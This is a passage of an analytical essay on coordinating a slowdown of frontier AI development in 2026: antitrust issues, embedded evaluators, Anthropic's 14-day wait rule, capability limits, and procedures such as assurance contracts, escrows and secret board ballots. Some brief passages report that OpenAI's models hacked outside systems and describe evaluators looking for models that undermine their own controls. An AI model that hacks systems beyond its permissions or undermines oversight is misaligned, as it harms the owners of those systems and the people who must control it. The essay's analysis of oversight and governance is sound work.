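The suit shows a legal difficulty with conditional promises. A company afraid of being overtaken would like to say that it will slow down if its rivals do. But that sounds like an offer, and a rival that replies "I agree" seems to be accepting it. An unconditional promise is legally safer, but it gives the company no assurance that anyone will follow. The law may therefore discourage the promise that a cautious company would find easiest to make.

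Amodei had already written in the essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Associated Press reported that he had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposed their own way of structuring the talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

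If all four companies had visibly slowed down after 12 September, the subscribers would have had a stronger claim that the companies had made a deal, but Sacks would have had less reason to doubt the companies' sincerity and call their statements a political manoeuvre.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on problems related to the debate about slowing AI development. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring.

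OpenAI says the three mishandled confidential information. They disputed this in their open letter to the company's safety bodies. They denied leaking a story to the news site The Information about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor, and wrote that the leak had undermined their work. Korbak said he had tried to follow the company's rules on dealing with outsiders while it was still writing them. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from what he shared, and understood that senior people supported him.

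Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she had permission to use for recruiting. She said she asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. The three had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that nobody had raised this with them.

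The letter gives only their side, and they had good reason to describe their conduct favourably, but it narrows the disagreement. Korbak and Balesni acknowledged working closely with outsiders, so the question in their cases is largely whether OpenAI had allowed this. The best evidence would be the rules in force at the time and the pair's messages to their managers. Both sides could be partly right if the rules were as unsettled as Korbak described.

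The dismissals are poor evidence that OpenAI punishes people for calling for a slowdown. Nearly 400 of its employees, including its chief scientist, had signed the July statement, and the company had endorsed it. Arranging a slowdown was riskier than signing a statement in favour of one, because people who arrange one have to talk to evaluators and competitors, and may have to tell them things their employer regards as secret.

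The dismissals could still make other employees more cautious. A colleague who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid anything that resembles it. In the earlier model of an open letter, even a small rise in the expected penalty for signing could make a letter fail.

Speaking only inside the company also has limits. Basu cited a 29 September report in *The New York Times* that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The company could do this without admitting that it had treated the researchers unfairly.

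### Evaluators inside the labs

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much less access. By then OpenAI had signed a weaker alternative to Altman's promise of 12 September, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it too, on 29 September. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

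President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala explained in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company could apparently comply with the accord by working with outside evaluators, even if it did not treat them like employees.

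Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. The arrangement is close to what Amodei had promised five weeks before the announcement.

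The public still has to rely on trust under this arrangement. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

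That right prevents a company from withholding evidence in secret. Readers can't check the missing evidence, but they know an outside group has seen it. Before October, they would have had to rely much more on Anthropic's own description.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

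These groups are independent specialists with serious questions to investigate, but they have a temporary project with a fixed scope rather than ongoing employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but thought it plainly fell short. The three dismissed researchers had been too pessimistic about METR, which was one of the four groups, but they were right to worry about limited access.

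Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. A company can get out of a strict promise by making a looser one and keeping that instead. It can then truthfully say that it kept its word, and people who don't remember the earlier promise will see no breach. OpenAI may still do what Altman said by expanding the pilot.

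The episode partly supports Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to copy it. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that attracted them to Anthropic. He claimed that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspected that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what recruits care about.

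OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise about evaluators within hours but has not yet matched what Anthropic has done. One would expect this if competitors can easily compare promises but only a few people can compare the access evaluators get.

Amodei had pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a broken promise at a lab can publish the finding, and perhaps embarrass the company, but cannot fine it or stop a release.

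### Speed limits

Progress in the most advanced AI models did not visibly slow that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that it scored 174 on an index combining many tests. The previous record was 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this single five-point gain equalled roughly four months of normal progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2's score about a week later.

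The releases did not break any promise made in September. Nobody had agreed to stop releasing models, and Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast". The labs had probably done much of the work on these models before the essay appeared. But if a declaration in favour of slowing down is compatible with record-breaking releases two months later, observers need something more specific to judge it by.

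Amodei announced a more specific plan on 30 November, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that he had himself recommended 60 to 90 days. He said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

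Suppose a lab takes 90 days to build each new frontier model with the help of the previous one. If the lab had to wait 14 days before using each new model, and made no progress during the wait, the cycle would lengthen by 16%, to 104 days. A 75-day wait would lengthen it by 83%. The lab could keep working with older models while it waited, so the actual delays would be smaller.

A 14-day wait does little to slow research at its present pace, but it would matter more if AI began to improve itself very quickly. If the lab could build the next model in ten days, the wait would more than double the cycle, to 24 days. Amodei called the measure a first step towards a speed limit because, however fast research became, each model would have to wait two weeks before it could help to build the next.

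The rule is precise enough to make clear what would count as a breach. Outsiders can't see which model Anthropic's researchers are using on a given day, but METR's team might be able to. Staff would know too, although the dismissals at OpenAI may make people at other labs hesitate to tell anyone. The penalty for a breach would be embarrassment, as with the promise about evaluators, so the 14-day wait is another case of tied hands.

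Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is closer to a sunk cost, because the company cannot get the time back. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei as calling it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the formula above, a lab with a four-week lead that delayed for six weeks would lose its lead and hold the frontier back by only four weeks.

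Amodei said that the delay had allowed Anthropic to move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times reported that the company had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. These steps partly meet Sacks's dare. However, outsiders must rely on Anthropic's account of when it would otherwise have started training, so they can't easily check how much time it gave up.

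On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal depends on other labs agreeing, so OpenAI is not bound by any new restriction until they do.

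Any such agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. A shared limit might bar any lab from going below a certain perplexity until it has shown that its safeguards work.

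Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. A lab could then make its model much better at writing software or hacking while staying within the limit.

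OpenAI had released its perplexity figures in November. Publishing such data is a more costly signal than endorsing an essay, because competitors may learn from it and the company cannot take it back. The release also gave the two labs something concrete to disagree about. They still have no common measure, so neither could prove that the other had exceeded a limit.

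## Procedures that slow or redirect the race

By November 2026 the invented dispute over a model's release had real counterparts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could safely release the most powerful new models, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

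An organisation can change when a declaration becomes binding, who sees it and what it depends on, even though it can't stop people from taking sides. This section tests each procedure on the same case. A lab's board meets on Monday to decide whether to delay a release, outside testers report on the Friday before, and 100 employees and the lab's investors are watching.

### Letting people take a commitment back

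The Boomerang protocol weakens the binding effect of a declaration by delaying it. Its designer had AI systems in mind, as a partial answer to the commitment races described earlier. It has four main rules:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, which nobody can shorten.
2. Before the period ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The decisions are opened afterwards.
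3. A party whose period ends later can make its decision depend on what an earlier party decides.
4. A later party can make a new offer and invite the earlier party to make its own decision depend on that offer.

Suppose a commitment becomes binding five days after it is announced. On Tuesday the chief executive announces that the model will ship this month, and on Wednesday the chair announces that he will block it. The chief executive's commitment would bind from Sunday and the chair's from Monday. On Friday the testers report a serious flaw, which lowers the value of winning for the chief executive from 4 to 2, as in the original example.

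The chair's best sealed decision is to withdraw only if she keeps her commitment. If she keeps it, withdrawing gets him 1 instead of the 0 from an open crisis. If she withdraws, he gets his way and a payoff of 4. He can't frighten her by deciding to hold out regardless, because she won't see his decision until hers is final. He might try to tell her privately, but under the protocol anyone who learns a sealed decision early can cancel the commitment.

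With only the first three rules, the flawed model would still ship, because the chief executive gets 2 by keeping her commitment and 1 by withdrawing it. The fourth rule lets the chair offer a compromise. On Saturday he proposes a small trial release if she withdraws. This is worth 3 to each of them, so she accepts. Without the flaw she would have refused, because winning would still have been worth 4. The test result therefore now affects the outcome. It could not when her announcement bound her at once, because the penalty of 2 for backing down would have reduced the value of the trial release to her from 3 to 1.

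The delay has drawbacks too. The board has to postpone its vote by three days because the chair's offer becomes final only on Thursday. Speaking first also remains an advantage. If neither had spoken, the flaw would have led the chief executive to give way and get 1 instead of 3.

The protocol also depends on everyone making their commitments through one system. A chief executive who tells a newspaper that the model will ship may face embarrassment from that day on if she backs down, even when company rules make her statement provisional. The board could discipline her, but that would not undo the publicity. The protocol has no record of use. The nearest real case in this account is the three months' notice that the editors of *Games and Economic Behavior* gave Elsevier, which left time to reconsider but produced no known reversal.

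The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes another problem with revocable commitments. A rival who knows that you will withdraw whenever your demands clash has a reason to demand more. The chair is in this position whenever he speaks second.

The group is more interested in making clashes less destructive while leaving each side's demands as they were. The chief executive and the chair might agree beforehand that if neither gives way, a private panel will settle the matter, giving each a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0. Both gain if they behave as before, but a milder crisis is less of a deterrent. In the equilibrium where each holds out at random, the chance that each holds out rises from one half to two thirds, so they clash 44% of the time instead of 25%, and their average payoff falls from 2 to 1.67. The group recognises this danger and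 expects parties to accept such an arrangement only if it doesn't encourage higher demands.

### Pledges that wait for company

An assurance contract is a pledge to contribute to a shared project only if enough other people join. Many crowdfunding sites work this way. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in 1989 that, under ideal conditions, a group using one will fund a project whenever it is worth its cost to them. Their result assumes that people know how much the others value the project, and colleagues at a lab may not know this.

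The contract helps people coordinate because nobody has to act alone. Suppose each employee gains 10 from a successful protest and loses 4 by taking part. If too few people sign, she loses nothing by signing. But if enough others sign without her, she gets 10 by staying out and only 6 by joining, so she may leave the protest to them.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying signers a small bonus if the contract fails. In the simplest version, the contract takes effect only if everyone asked signs it. An employee who signs then gets 6 instead of 0 if all the others sign, and the bonus instead of nothing if somebody refuses. Signing is better either way, so everyone signs and the organiser never pays the bonus. A large lab could not use this version, because one dissenting employee would block it. A bonus might also attract people who don't intend to stop work.

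*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, applies the idea to work on AI. Each researcher would promise to stop improving AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed. They could take leave, walk out or insist on doing only safety work. The plan starts with a survey of what numbers people would accept. If enough are interested, a website would then check each signer's employer and keep signers' names secret until the pledge took effect. It would publish only a running count for each lab, with the labs' names hidden.

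Suppose there are three labs and N is 100. Lab A has 140 signatures, lab B has 125 and lab C has 99. Nobody stops work, although 364 people have promised to. If one more person at lab C signs, 365 people stop.

A rule that needed only 300 signatures in total would already have taken effect, but it would also take effect with 200 at lab A, 100 at lab B and none at lab C. Lab C could then continue at full speed and perhaps overtake the others. Requiring 100 signatures at each lab prevents this, but it gives every lab's staff a veto and makes the pledge harder to trigger as the number of labs grows. The proposal's provisional list has seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each lab independently had an 80% chance of reaching its target, all seven would reach it only 21% of the time, compared with 51% for three labs.

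Researchers would need to be able to revoke a pledge, for instance when they change jobs. If lab C had exactly 100 signatures, its target, and the other labs had not yet reached theirs, its managers could delay the stoppage by persuading just one signer to revoke.

The author acknowledges that signers could lose their jobs, and that foreign researchers on some American visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The website also has to verify people's employment without alerting their lab, and the author sees no way to check a work email address without some risk. A commenter objected that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers. The author thought labs still needed their researchers but agreed that time might be running out for a walkout to have a major effect.

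Conditional pledges could greatly affect the board's dispute. One of the open letters described earlier ended with a single name because nobody was willing to sign second. If all 100 employees instead privately pledge to sign once enough others do, every condition can be met at the same time, and all 100 names appear together.

Conditional pledges are useful if the employees had private doubts they were afraid to voice. But some may have made their pledges conditional because they assumed that colleagues who signed would know something. Their pledges could then trigger one another even if hardly anyone had seen evidence against the model. The board would face 100 names at once, instead of a rising count that gave it time to respond.

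A visible trigger can also lead the other side to act sooner. If the pledge takes effect at 60 signatures and the count stands at 55 on Thursday, the chief executive has a reason to ship that evening, before the testers report. The organisers could reduce this risk by hiding the count until a closing date and leaving a few days between the trigger and the stoppage. They could also have employees stop work only if 60 of them sign and the testers find a serious flaw.

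### Asking chief executives for a conditional pause

The campaign Stop The AI Race asks the chief executive of every major lab to make a similar promise publicly, to pause frontier model development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people to march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco on 21 March, a few weeks after Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, estimated that another march in July drew a crowd in the low hundreds. He had joined because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it.

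Executives have come close to making the promise but haven't adopted the campaign's wording. According to the campaign, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Sloan quoted a statement from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, that if developers could verify one another's behaviour, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as others near the frontier did too. This is a prediction rather than a promise, and the verification system it depends on doesn't yet exist.

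Dario Amodei wrote in November that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that on 6 December he said the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low" but said "we should try". He considered a slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would restrict China's access to technology and China would limit its own AI because the technology might threaten the Communist Party.

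Sam Altman answered less directly, saying that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its training and that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that other technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Under the campaign's condition, one such company is enough to prevent a pause.

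An executive's promise to pause if every rival does too is weak evidence of how much that executive wants to slow down. Someone who is sure that at least one rival will refuse can make it without expecting ever to stop. Refusing to make such an undemanding promise is somewhat better evidence that an executive doesn't want a pause, but an executive might also refuse because of the antitrust risk or doubts that anyone could check what the others were doing.

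A promise to pause when the others pause also leaves open who stops first. If every lab makes this promise, they all keep their word whether they all stop or all carry on. An assurance contract avoids this by making the promise depend on signatures instead of behaviour. For example, the labs could agree that if all of them have signed by 1 March, all of them will stop on 1 April.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which failed safety tests trigger a pause. In the first, a developer whose model fails pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, a group of developers agrees beforehand to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause. Developers resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. The scheme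 bases pauses on evidence about the models, but test results can be ambiguous, a problem Anthropic described when it rewrote its policy.

A conditional pause would help with only part of the argument at Monday's board meeting. If the chief executive opposes a delay because rivals will overtake the lab, a joint pause would address her objection. But the testers have found a flaw in this lab's model that rivals' models may not have. The rivals may then have no reason to stop, and the board has to decide whether to delay alone.

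### Holding names in escrow

An employee who has seen something wrong may keep quiet because the first person to speak takes most of the risk. For cases of sexual harassment, *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes that a victim give her complaint to a trusted intermediary. The intermediary keeps it secret until a set number of other people have complained about the same person, then sends all the complaints to the authorities together.

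The escrow preserves the complaints' value as evidence and protects the people who make them. Nobody filing a complaint knows whether an earlier one exists, so a later complaint can't be a copy unless people collude. If two people independently describe the same behaviour, each account makes the other more believable. The board can't assume this independence with an open letter, because everyone who signs has read the same text.

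At the lab, an engineer who thinks her managers have misreported a safety test could give an outside law firm a written account of what she saw. The firm would forward it to the board once another engineer had reported a problem with the same test. The board would then have accounts from people whose jobs the firm had confirmed. When employees talk anonymously to a reporter, as they did to Mills, the directors can't easily tell who is speaking or how many saw the problem themselves.

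Suppose that without an escrow, each engineer who has seen the problem has a 20% chance of telling the board. With an escrow, each has a 60% chance of depositing a complaint, and none goes to the board alone. The table shows how often the board would find out.

| Engineers who saw the problem | No escrow | Escrow that needs two | Escrow that needs three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 20% | 0% | 0% |
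| **Three** | 49% | 65% | 22% |
| **Five** | 67% | 91% | 68% |

The escrow helps when several people know about the problem and the required number of complaints is low. If only one person knows, her complaint stays sealed while she waits for others to complain. Ayres and Unkovic therefore wanted people to remain free to complain directly after making a deposit. They also thought escrows worked best where wrongdoing was underreported and several people were likely to know of it.

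An escrow can hold offers as well as complaints. In a scheme that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in 1983, a buyer and a seller each give a sealed price to a third party. If the buyer offers $100 and the seller would take $80, they trade at $90. If the prices don't overlap, there is no trade. The chief executive could submit the longest delay she would accept, and the chair the shortest he would accept. If she writes four weeks and he writes two, the intermediary announces three. If their limits don't overlap, neither has conceded anything in public. Each has a reason to exaggerate, though, so they may miss a deal both would have accepted.

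Such schemes have a mixed record. Linda Babcock and Claudia Landeo found in laboratory experiments that the option of a settlement escrow could make bargaining substantially more efficient. But when Nebraska offered one to people in civil lawsuits over money, they deposited 252 offers and settled one case. The state dropped the programme in 2004. That year, 773 people at Yale used an escrow to name people they would like to date, one per deposit. Their 5,143 deposits revealed 856 mutual matches.

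The Yale students named nearly seven people each, so they had many chances of a match, whereas a party to a lawsuit needs a match with one particular opponent, who may want something very different. The chief executive and the chair are in much the same position as Nebraska's litigants. Employees with similar worries are closer to the Yale students, but they have much more to lose if the intermediary leaks their names.

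### Private judgements and secret ballots

Directors can also write down their views before they hear from one another. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts give anonymous written estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This reduces the risk of a cascade because the first person to speak no longer influences everyone's first estimate.

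As the experiment with the lines showed, people who write down an answer resist a mistaken majority but may also cling to their answer. The lab's directors could reduce that risk by writing a probability and a condition instead of a verdict. On Thursday, a director might write that the model is 70% likely to be safe, and that she would vote for a delay if the testers found a way around its safeguards. To be consistent on Monday, she would then have to vote according to what the testers found. The board secretary can circulate the notes without names before the discussion starts.

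A secret ballot at the end lowers the expected penalty for changing sides. In the earlier example, a director who would lose 50 units by reversing ignored the 80% test, because following it was worth only 45. If a secret ballot leaves a one in four chance that people will work out how he voted, his expected penalty falls to 12.5, and he would respond even to the 70% test, which was worth 22.

Secrecy is hard to keep on a small board. If all seven directors vote for a delay, everyone knows how each voted. A secret ballot also hides who was right, so shareholders can't reward good judgement or remove a director who is repeatedly wrong. The board could keep a sealed record of the votes and open it a few years later, as the Federal Reserve does with its transcripts.

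The staff could vote in secret too. A ballot would protect employees who favour the release from pressure to sign a letter, and would show the board how many had abstained. But one side can use the result to put pressure on the other. British unions have had to hold secret ballots before strikes since the 1980s to keep their legal protection, and they often use a large vote in favour as leverage with the employer without then striking. A vote held on Thursday would also record what employees thought before they had seen the test results.

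### Publishing the reasons with the decision

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without giving examples, employees had to draw their own conclusions. A board can avoid this by making it a rule to publish its reasons with its decision. Since 2015, the Bank of England has released its interest-rate decisions together with the minutes and votes.

Before the test results arrive, the lab's directors could draft one statement for a delay and another for a release, each listing the results that would justify that decision. After voting on Monday, they would complete the relevant draft and publish it with a date for reviewing the decision. Staff and investors could then consider the board's evidence as well as one another's reactions. Writing the drafts would also show the directors which claims they could not yet support.

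The publication rule makes silence more damaging, which gives directors a reason to follow it. In the earlier example, the OpenAI employee thought a board with a good reason had a 30% chance of staying silent, and she still had 31% confidence in the directors by Sunday night. If a publication rule had cut that chance to 5%, her confidence would have fallen to 7%.

Anthropic did something close to this on 30 November, when Amodei announced and explained the company's delay in the same essay. He wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", The Straits Times reported, so investors who might have suspected a hidden accident had an immediate explanation. The shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, but the price is volatile, and one rise doesn't show that the explanation calmed anyone. Announcing a short delay is also much easier than dismissing a founder.

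A board can satisfy the rule with a page of vague sentences. Lawyers may insist on vagueness if the evidence is second-hand, and some details of a security flaw would help attackers if published. The reasons are also a new public declaration. If the directors write that the model is too dangerous to release, they may be embarrassed to release it in March after engineers have fixed the flaw. Releasing it then is easier if the directors also wrote what would change their minds.

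They should also say what will happen to the model in the meantime. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company's own use of a model can be risky too.

### Choosing between them

Some of these procedures conflict. The running count in the researchers' pledge is meant to show the public how worried researchers are and to give signers time to prepare, but an escrow works better if nobody knows the count. Organisers who want to combine the two could publish the count once, on the closing date.

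A secret ballot conflicts with a rule that each director must sign the published reasons. The board could instead publish unsigned reasons from the majority and the minority. Boomerang is also hard to combine with private judgements, because it starts with people announcing what they want. The directors would have to write their notes before anyone posts a provisional commitment, and the chief executive may already have spoken by then.

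None of the delays is neutral. Five days to reconsider, or a week between a trigger and a stoppage, may suit those who want the model held back. But if the dispute is over withdrawing a dangerous model already in use, the same five days favour those who want to leave it running. A board could address this by deciding beforehand what happens to the model until a decision is made.

| Procedure | Who has to adopt it | Who could defeat it |
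|---|---|---|
| **Delay before a commitment binds** | The board, for everyone who speaks for the lab | Anyone who briefs a reporter |
| **Researchers' pledge** | Employees at every lab, and an outside host | The staff of any one lab |
| **Conditional pause** | Every major lab's chief executive, probably with governments' help | Any one lab |
| **Escrow** | An intermediary whom employees trust | An intermediary who leaks |
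| **Private judgements and secret ballot** | The board | Directors who have already declared |
| **Reasons published with the decision** | The board | Directors who agree on a vague text |

The lab's board could adopt private judgements, a secret ballot and the publication rule by itself before Monday. It could also pay for an escrow, although employees might trust it more if an outside evaluator or law firm ran it. The conditional pause would take much longer because it depends on competitors, some of them in China.

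The chief executive and the chair are more likely to agree on rules while the lab has no disputed model, when neither knows who will want to ship the next one and who will want to wait. A chief executive who expects to speak first has little reason to accept rules that would take away her advantage, and the chair will suspect any rule she proposes during a dispute.
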